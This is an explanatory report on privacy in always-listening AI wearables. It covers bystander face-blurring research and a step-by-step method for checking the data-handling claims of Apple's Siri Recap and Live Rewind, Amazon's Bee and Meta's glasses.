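The usual filter for cameras blurs every face before the device saves the picture. The software only has to detect a face, so it can protect people without identifying them. Participants in Wang and colleagues' interviews scored this filter 5.6 and 5.4 for protection. One owner worried about the battery, because their glasses could already record only four ten-minute videos on a charge. Another pointed out that software can't easily distinguish the person the wearer means to film from a bystander.

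*BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) tests a system that blurs faces in live video on a Google Pixel 8 Pro at 30 frames a second, before the phone stores or sends anything. It detects faces up to about 10 metres away, where a face is only about 20 pixels wide. Beyond about eight people, the phone's graphics processor can't keep up with the video. A railway station would exceed that limit, and glasses have much less power than a phone.

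As Al Aaraj and Markopoulou acknowledge, people whose faces are blurred may still be recognisable from their clothes, build or surroundings. These people also can't see that their faces have been blurred, and one of the interviewed researchers thought they would therefore feel just as uncomfortable as before.

### Letting bystanders signal that they object

BLINDSPOT is mainly meant to let bystanders choose whether to be blurred, using one of three signals. The first is a hand swipe across the face, from the bystander's left to right to ask for blurring and from right to left to cancel it. The second is a small light on the chest, which blinks an 18-bit message in 0.6 seconds. The third is a tag with ultra-wideband radio, a short-range technology that can measure a device's distance and direction.

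The phone then has to match each signal to the right face. It estimates the face's distance from its size on the screen, separately estimates the distance of the hand, light or tag, and rejects the signal if the two distances differ by more than 10%. This stops someone standing close to the camera from cancelling the blur on a person far behind them.

The results for one person standing still in normal indoor light, and for six people moving around, were:

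| Signal | What the bystander needs | Greatest range | Correct, one person | Correct, six people moving | Delay for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand swipe | Nothing | 3 m | 90–100% | 82.5% | 0.15–0.2 s |
| Blinking light | A small light | 10 m | 85–100% | 81.7% | About 0.6 s |
| Radio tag | An ultra-wideband tag | 10 m | 85–100% | 90% | About 2 s |

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou ran each single-person test 20 times, so one failure moves a result by five percentage points. In their brightest test, at 1,000 lux, the phone read the blinking light correctly only 65% of the time from 10 metres away. Direct sunlight can be 50 times brighter, so the light might be useless on a summer street. Only the hand swipe produced false detections, in 9% of trials with six people moving.

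The radio tag's two-second delay leaves about 60 frames unblurred, and someone walking at the tested speed covers 2.4 metres in that time. In the demonstrations, people are visible unless they ask to be blurred. A designer could instead blur everyone by default and reveal people only when a signal is received. A missed signal would then leave someone blurred in the wearer's picture instead of exposing someone who had refused.

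Getting anyone to use BLINDSPOT is the harder problem. The tags are custom-built, no common standard exists, and glasses from a manufacturer that hasn't adopted the system wouldn't respond to any signal. Phones could eventually replace the tags, since many already contain ultra-wideband radios. But bystanders would still have to notice the camera first, and BLINDSPOT protects only their faces, so it wouldn't stop a microphone under a sleeve from recording their voices.

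Wang and colleagues' participants also objected to gestures in principle. One said that asking people to make them was "transferring the burden to the victim". None of the owners chose gestures for public places. They rated a system that sends permission requests to nearby phones 5.8 for protection but only 2.6 for ease of use, because a tourist might have to negotiate with a hundred people before taking one picture. One owner preferred telling the wearer, "don't record me". This works well between acquaintances, as long as the person knows they are being recorded.

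### Recognising people who have refused

Refusing once for all devices would be more convenient, but each device would then have to recognise the person by comparing every passing face or voice with a stored list. An earlier system, Cardea, did this with faces that people had registered in advance. One researcher in Wang and colleagues' interviews called the result "an extremely dangerous dataset". Glasses that can do this can also recognise anyone else if given a different list.

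The arithmetic is discouraging too. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability f, the chance that a passer-by matches at least one of N people on the list is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If a million people are on the list of those who have refused recording, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the device has a 63% chance of wrongly matching a passer-by to someone on the list. It would therefore treat most passers-by as if they had refused. A stricter match would reduce these errors but miss more of the people who really had refused.

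Under Illinois biometric law, a company would need a person's written permission to store their faceprint, even if it used the faceprint only to honor that person's request to keep their face out of its system.

BLINDSPOT ties a person's refusal to be recorded to a position in the picture rather than to an identity. The drawback is that when a face leaves the view, the phone drops its link to the radio tag, and the person has to signal again. The tag could also be used to track the person if it always broadcast the same address, so a product based on this idea should change the address often.

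For a life log, it makes more sense to recognise people who have agreed to be recorded than people who have refused. Someone who agrees could enrol a voice sample once on the wearer's phone, and the phone could discard speech from anyone it didn't recognise. It would still have to measure each stranger's voice briefly to check for a match, which might itself need a legal justification. But it could do that in isolated hardware and delete the measurement at once, and it wouldn't need a list of people who had refused.

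### The case for the devices

Defenders of the Apple Watch features argue that the alternatives are worse. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) contrasts Apple's approach with gadgets that record entire conversations. Hardy (2026), in *Apple Watch Live Rewind and Siri Recap sound creepy*, writes that the features aren't the obvious privacy violations they might seem. Both are off until the wearer turns them on, and nobody can replay a bystander's voice or post it online. These limits benefit Dana, who would be worse off next to a cheap voice recorder.

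Apple also bars people under 18 from using the two features. This protects young wearers, but an adult's device can still pick up the speech of children nearby.

Apple compares Siri Recap's summaries to notes someone might jot down after a conversation. The comparison is fair for the talk with Dana, because the wearer could write "Dana, hospital, 14 March" in a diary and few people would object. It works badly for the café, because people can only write down what they noticed, and Cox's watch summarized things that Cox hadn't heard. Taking notes by hand also takes effort, so people do it for conversations that matter to them, while a watch can summarize every conversation. Strangers who talk loudly in public accept that somebody may overhear them, but they don't necessarily accept a searchable summary of what they said.

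Help for people with disabilities is a stronger argument. The watch can alert a deaf wearer to a siren or a doorbell without keeping a record of anyone's speech. Someone who is hard of hearing can use Live Rewind to read a sentence they missed, and by default the text soon disappears. US wiretap law already accommodates this kind of help, since its definition of a listening device excludes hearing aids that correct a person's hearing "to not better than normal". A watch that summarises a phone call in another room does far more than correct the wearer's hearing to normal.

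Unlike the other groups, people with memory loss need a lasting record. They may also not remember to ask for permission. Family members and carers could agree once and enrol their voices, so that the device keeps their conversations and discards everyone else's. The wearer would then lose a new doctor's instructions unless the doctor also agreed to be included.

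## Checking a product's privacy claims step by step

A buyer can't look inside a company's servers, so checking a device's privacy starts with closely reading what the company has written about it. Apple and Amazon both say their listening devices never store audio, but Apple's Siri Recap can delete its notes after a week, while Amazon's Bee keeps paying subscribers' conversations with no time limit.

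### The procedure

1. Copy the company's exact words, with their date and the product they cover. Apple's support page on its watch features carries the date 3 November 2026, but Rijo found that Apple's press releases had linked to the same address since 9 September. The text still describes the features as coming "later this year". A saved copy makes later changes easy to spot.
2. List every kind of data, from raw audio to backups, and follow each one from the microphone to its last copy.
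3. Mark each place where the data is readable, including wherever software transcribes, summarises or searches it.
4. Find out who has the key in each of those places. If the company hasn't published this, ask its support staff, "If I lose every device and forget my password, can I get my log back?" and "What would you give the police if they had a warrant?"
5. Write down how long each copy lasts and what else the company may do with it, such as training models or choosing adverts.
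6. Test whatever an owner can test.
7. List the claims that remain, and whom the wearer has to trust for each one.

Rewriting each claim in the form "[who] can't read [which data] at [which stage] because [reason]" shows what it leaves out. Apple's claim about syncing becomes "Apple can't read saved summaries in iCloud because only the wearer's devices have the keys", which fills every blank. "We never store audio" fills only the blank for the data.

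### Tests an owner can run

A tester can find out whether a device uploads audio or text by measuring how much data it sends. Apps encrypt their traffic, and many won't connect through tools that try to decrypt it, but a home router can still count the bytes. The tester first leaves the device in silence for an hour to see how much the phone sends when nobody is speaking, then has somebody read a book aloud beside it for an hour.

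At 150 words a minute, the reader gets through 9,000 words in an hour, which is about 50 kilobytes of text or 10.8 MB of compressed speech at the rate used earlier. A result of a few hundred kilobytes is harder to interpret, because the text and its embeddings would come to about 330 kilobytes, while a speech codec running at 1.5 kbit/s could fit the whole hour into 675 kilobytes. The tester should keep counting uploaded data for a day, because the app may wait until the phone is charging to send it, and should include anything the wearable sends over its own connection.

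An offline test helps show where a product processes data. The tester turns off the phone's Wi-Fi and mobile data, leaves Bluetooth on and holds a short conversation. If a transcript appears, the phone or the wearable produced it. If it appears only after the phone reconnects, a server probably produced it, and the size of the upload suggests whether the phone had been saving audio or text while offline.

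A second offline test is to leave the phone at home and talk for ten minutes while wearing the device. If those ten minutes later appear in the log, the device must have stored the audio, or text made from it, until it reconnected to the phone. A company may still say it "never stores" audio if it deletes the audio after processing, but someone who finds a lost device might be able to recover whatever it hasn't yet deleted.

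In 2012, the cryptographer Matthew Green suggested a test of who holds the keys. In his scenario, a user drops their phone in a mud puddle, then slips in the puddle and forgets their passwords. If the company can still give the user their data, it can also read the data. The tester can try this by storing an invented log, resetting the password by email, and signing in on a phone that has never held the log.

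If the old transcripts appear, the company almost certainly has a usable key. If they don't, the company could still have one but not offer recovery. Recovering the transcripts through a recovery contact or a long saved code isn't evidence that the company has a key, because the wearer supplied the missing secret.

The tester can then export the account's data and compare it with the list of everything the device creates. If the export has no embeddings, profile facts or location records, the company may have none, or it may have left them out. People in the EU and the UK can ask a company for all the personal data it has about them, and the company normally has to answer within a month. To check deletion, the tester can use the two planted sentences described earlier, but only in the places a customer can search.

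None of these tests shows what a server does with data after receiving it.

### Following a conversation through Siri Recap

Suppose the talk with Dana lasts ten minutes. It makes about 19 MB of raw audio and 1,500 words of text. Drawing on Apple's support page and on the passages of its longer privacy paper quoted by WIRED, the conversation goes through these stages:

| Stage | Where it happens | What is readable there | When Apple deletes it |
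|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting speech | Watch | Sound, which a small model checks for speech | Apple says this model records nothing |
| Holding the audio | Watch's Secure Exclave | Up to 19 MB of audio | Once the watch has sent it to the phone |
| Transcribing and condensing | iPhone's Secure Exclave | Audio, then 1,500 words, then fewer than 750 | Immediately after processing |
| Screening for harmful terms | iPhone | The condensed text | Not specified on the support page |
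| Writing the summary | Private Cloud Compute | The condensed text, its context and the summary | After returning the summary |
| Reading | Siri app on the wearer's devices | The summary | After up to 7 days if the wearer sets this, unless they save it |
| Syncing | iCloud | Nothing, with two-factor authentication and a device passcode | When the wearer deletes the summary |

9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work* quotes Apple as saying that, in the first stage, the model "simply detects whether a conversation has started". The watch encrypts the audio before sending it to the phone. Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) adds that the encryption keys belong to particular devices and change over time, so someone who finds a lost watch shouldn't be able to get past conversations from it.

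The hardware requirements fit this account. Apple's music and siren detection work with phones as old as the iPhone 11, but Siri Recap needs an iPhone 16 or later, the first models whose Secure Exclave can pair with the one in the watch. If the phone transcribed speech in ordinary memory, Apple would have less reason to exclude older phones.

The context sent to the server should be checked as carefully as the text. According to Apple's paper, this context can include the wearer's city, state and country, as well as calendar data that helps the server choose a title. A calendar entry called "Visit Dana, oncology" could therefore reveal an illness to the server even if the condensed transcript never mentions it.

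Privacy Guides calls this arrangement "distinctly less secure than purely on-device processing" because the server has to decrypt the text. That is true, although the company's staff would have to defeat the protections of Private Cloud Compute to read the decrypted text. Summaries on the phone are probably easier to reach, since anyone who can unlock the phone may be able to open the Siri app and read a week of them.

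It is unclear how long the summaries last. Apple promises that "Your data auto-deletes if you take no action", which implies that deletion is automatic. But the next sentence says recaps "can be set to" delete after up to seven days, which implies that someone has to turn deletion on. A tester can find out by accepting the default settings, holding an invented conversation and looking for its summary on the eighth day.

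As for secondary use, Apple says Private Cloud Compute uses the text only to answer the request. Apple may also use what it calls "privacy-preserving techniques" to collect data from people who have agreed to share Device Analytics, so a cautious wearer can leave that setting off.

### Does Siri Recap make a transcript?

Apple says that "Siri Recap doesn't produce a transcript", but further down the same page it says the phone transcribes the audio and sends a condensed version of the transcript to Apple's servers. Both statements can be true only if "produce" means "give to the wearer".

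The phone's isolated hardware briefly holds a full transcript. A shorter version then goes to the server, and the wearer receives only the summary. Apple could have avoided the confusion by writing, "Siri Recap makes a temporary transcript and keeps only the summary."

A court that demands the wearer's records next month can get the summary but not the 1,500 words. An attacker who breaks into the phone's Secure Exclave while it is working could read all 1,500. An attacker who breaks into the right server at the right moment could read up to 750, enough to include Dana's hospital date and the arrangement about the cat.

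### What remains on trust

An iPhone owner can check part of this path with the Apple Intelligence Report, a log of cloud requests found in the settings under Privacy & Security. The owner can choose a period, hold a scripted conversation and then export the report.

Siri Recap shouldn't be able to finish a summary while the phone is offline. In the reading test, the phone should send fewer than 4,500 words, or about 25 kilobytes, for an hour of speech, plus the context and ordinary network traffic. An upload of 10 MB would suggest that audio was leaving the phone. A person in the room should do the reading, because Apple uses information about what the phone is playing to recognise speech from music or podcasts.

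Forensic specialists can go further by doing a full extraction of the phone's files. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* predicts that this should turn up no audio if the system works as Apple describes. Finding none, however, wouldn't prove that the isolated hardware had kept nothing.

The wearer has to trust Apple for the rest, or rely on researchers who have inspected parts of the system. This includes whether the watch and phone delete the audio, how the server software behaves, and where the servers are. The programmer Simon Willison notes that some of Apple's cloud models run in Google's data centres. Apple says on its support page that Private Cloud Compute writes the summaries, but doesn't say whose data centres it uses.

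A product can also work differently in practice than its design suggests, as when Cox's watch summarised other people's conversations. Cox used beta software, so anyone judging the watch should repeat the tests on the version that customers receive.

### How Live Rewind differs

Live Rewind uses the same isolated hardware for a much smaller job. It continuously holds the last 15 seconds of sound, about 480 kilobytes of raw audio or 37 words of ordinary speech. When the wearer double-presses the crown, the watch sends that audio to the iPhone's Secure Exclave. The phone transcribes it, deletes it and returns the text to the watch. WIRED reports that if the phone isn't available, the transfer fails and the audio disappears.

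This gives the tester two predictions to check. Live Rewind should work with the phone's internet connection off, and it should fail when the phone is left at home.

By default, Live Rewind keeps less than Siri Recap and sends nothing to a server. But it shows people's exact words, and a wearer who saves them has a more precise record than Siri Recap provides. In principle, the wearer could save a whole ten-minute conversation with 40 double-presses, though the watch would chime each time.

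People easily confuse the two features. A commenter on Tsai's blog complained that technically minded acquaintances kept defending the watch by saying "it's only 15s", apparently without realising that another feature can summarise conversations all day.

### What Bee's makers have published

While Bee's microphone is on, software transcribes the speech it picks up, deletes the audio, and uses the text for summaries, to-dos and longer-term insights. *I tried Amazon's Bee wearable* reports that the records are stored in the cloud. Bee says on its product page that trusted partners are testing on-device models but that it isn't ready to release them broadly, so most processing presumably still happens on servers.

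Bee collects more than speech. To work well, the app requests access to the phone's location, photos, contacts, calendar and notifications. Customers can also connect email and health data. During setup, Bee learns to recognise the owner's voice, and a promise to delete recordings doesn't necessarily cover the data it computes to do this.

Bee's free Basic plan stores this data for 14 days, while Pro, at $11.99 a month, has unlimited storage. Someone who has 20 conversations a day would have 280 stored on Basic and 7,300 after a year on Pro. People who bought the older Bee Pioneer before 15 October 2026 keep their existing features for free.

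Only Bee's Pro customers can see transcripts. Bee may delete Basic customers' transcripts, or it may keep them for 14 days and hide them. New customers get Pro free for 30 days. After that trial ends, a tester could find out which Bee does by recording a conversation on Basic, upgrading the next day and checking whether the transcript appears.

The hardest claim to assess is Amazon's promise, in a January 2026 post, that neither it nor Bee can open a customer's transcripts and summaries. Amazon attributed this to "a new layer of privacy" but did not explain there how the layer works.

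Bee's product page lists encryption at rest and in transit, regular outside security audits and a "privacy-first architecture". BGR found similar statements on Bee's support pages (*Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*). Encryption at rest and in transit isn't enough to support Amazon's claim, because the operator may have the keys for both.

Amazon could still be telling the truth. A server could transcribe the speech, encrypt the transcript so that only the customer's phone can decrypt it, and delete the original. Amazon could not then read the stored transcript, though its server would have read it once. Bee would have to search months of conversations on the phone, or have the phone send the relevant passages back. Alternatively, the servers could do all this inside attested hardware. Or the "layer" could be a rule in Amazon's software that blocks its staff, which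 an administrator might be able to change.

To choose between these explanations, a buyer needs to know who has the keys, where Bee computes its insights, and whether the phone checks the server's software before sending anything. Neither the January post nor the product page includes this information. Bee also offers Pro customers "top AI models," but its help page doesn't name the companies that run them.

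A tester could use Bee's developer interface to request a conversation from a computer that has never connected to the phone. If the request returns readable text with only an ordinary access token, a server can decrypt the log, unless the token itself contains the key.

Bee's documents are also hard to reconcile on AI training. On its product page, Bee promises "No AI model training with your data". Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2026), a general notice that also appears on Bee's website, allows Amazon to use personal information to develop generative AI. The specific promise may override the general notice, but a customer should ask Amazon to confirm in writing that it does. Amazon does promise in the notice that it won't weaken protections for data it has already collected unless the affected customers consent.

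The phrase "unless customers choose to share their data" may cover a lot. Amazon now lets customers connect Bee to Alexa+, which can read out their summaries, and to its shop, whose homepage can recommend products they have mentioned. Both features require Amazon's systems to process some of the conversation, or facts taken from it. A wearer who connects the shop for help buying dish soap might not think of that as sharing a conversation with Amazon.

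Until Amazon explains the mechanism, a buyer should treat the claim as a promise about the company's conduct. Such a promise has value because US regulators can punish a company for deceiving its customers, but it protects much less against an intruder.

### Meta's glasses

Meta's reviewers can listen to stored voice recordings from its glasses, so a recovery test isn't needed to tell whether Meta can read this data. Meta doesn't claim that the glasses leave no audio behind.

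The wake word is a looser limit on what the glasses send than a buyer might expect. Some commands, such as "pause music" while a song is playing, work without it, so the glasses must be listening for those words too.

Owners can see and delete recordings in the app and download transcripts with related data, such as the glasses' serial number and the type of request. To look for accidental activations, an owner could wear the glasses for a day without speaking to the assistant, then check the app for recordings.

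### The three products compared

| Question | Siri Recap | Bee | Meta's AI glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the data sit? | Summaries on the wearer's devices, with encrypted copies in iCloud | In the cloud | Voice recordings on Meta's servers; photos on the wearer's devices until they share them |
| Where does processing happen? | Watch and iPhone, then Private Cloud Compute | Mostly on servers | Mostly on Meta's servers for AI requests |
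| Who holds the keys? | The wearer's devices, for synced summaries | Unclear; Amazon says neither it nor Bee can open transcripts | Meta can read the voice recordings |
| How long does the data last? | Up to 7 days with automatic deletion on; saved summaries until the wearer deletes them | 14 days on Basic, no limit on Pro | Voice recordings up to a year by default; accidental ones up to 90 days after Meta detects them |
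| Whom did the device record? | The wearer and people nearby, as text only | The wearer and people nearby, as text only | The wearer, plus background voices and anyone in view of the camera |

Siri Recap and Bee make the same promise about audio but differ on most rows of the table. Apple explains why it can't open synced summaries, but Amazon's January post doesn't include a comparable explanation. Apple deletes the transcript, while Bee keeps it for paying customers. Bee is also designed to combine months of conversations with email and health data, whereas Siri Recap writes short notes on separate conversations.

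Bee does better than Siri Recap in one respect. It shows a green light when it is capturing, while Siri Recap gives people nearby no such signal.

### Wordings that often mislead

The main problem with these phrases is that buyers can easily take them to mean more than the company has promised:

| Wording | What to check |
|---|---|
| "We never store audio" | Whether the company keeps transcripts, summaries or voice profiles |
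| "Processed in real time" | Where the processing happens; this describes only its speed |
| "Processed, not recorded" | What text comes out, and whether local law covers listening as well as recording |
| "Encrypted at rest and in transit" | Whether the company has the keys |
| "Only you can access it" | Whether encryption enforces this, or only software permissions and staff rules |
| "Unless you choose to share" | Which features count as sharing, and whether turning one on exposes old data |
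| "Automatically deleted" | Whether the setting is on by default, and what happens to saved items and backups |
| "Deletions are permanent and immediate" | How deletion can reach nightly backups immediately |
| "Third parties can audit it" | Whether anyone has, what they examined, and where they published the results |
| "We don't sell your data" | What the company does with the data itself, such as advertising or training AI |

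Critics have particularly objected to the distinction between processing and recording. Dr. Drang, quoted by Tsai, mocked Apple's statement that audio "flows" into the watch's protected hardware, implying that the choice of verb doesn't change what the watch does. *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic*, a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, notes that states such as California usually restrict eavesdropping as well as recording.

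Broad statements can also be wrong about details. Apple says that, across all four of its watch's listening features, "none of your data is ever accessible to Apple". But when the wearer looks up a song, the watch sends the song's acoustic signature to Shazam, which Apple owns. Apple's claim covers all of the wearer's data, so it is wrong here, even if few people will mind Apple learning which song was playing in a café.
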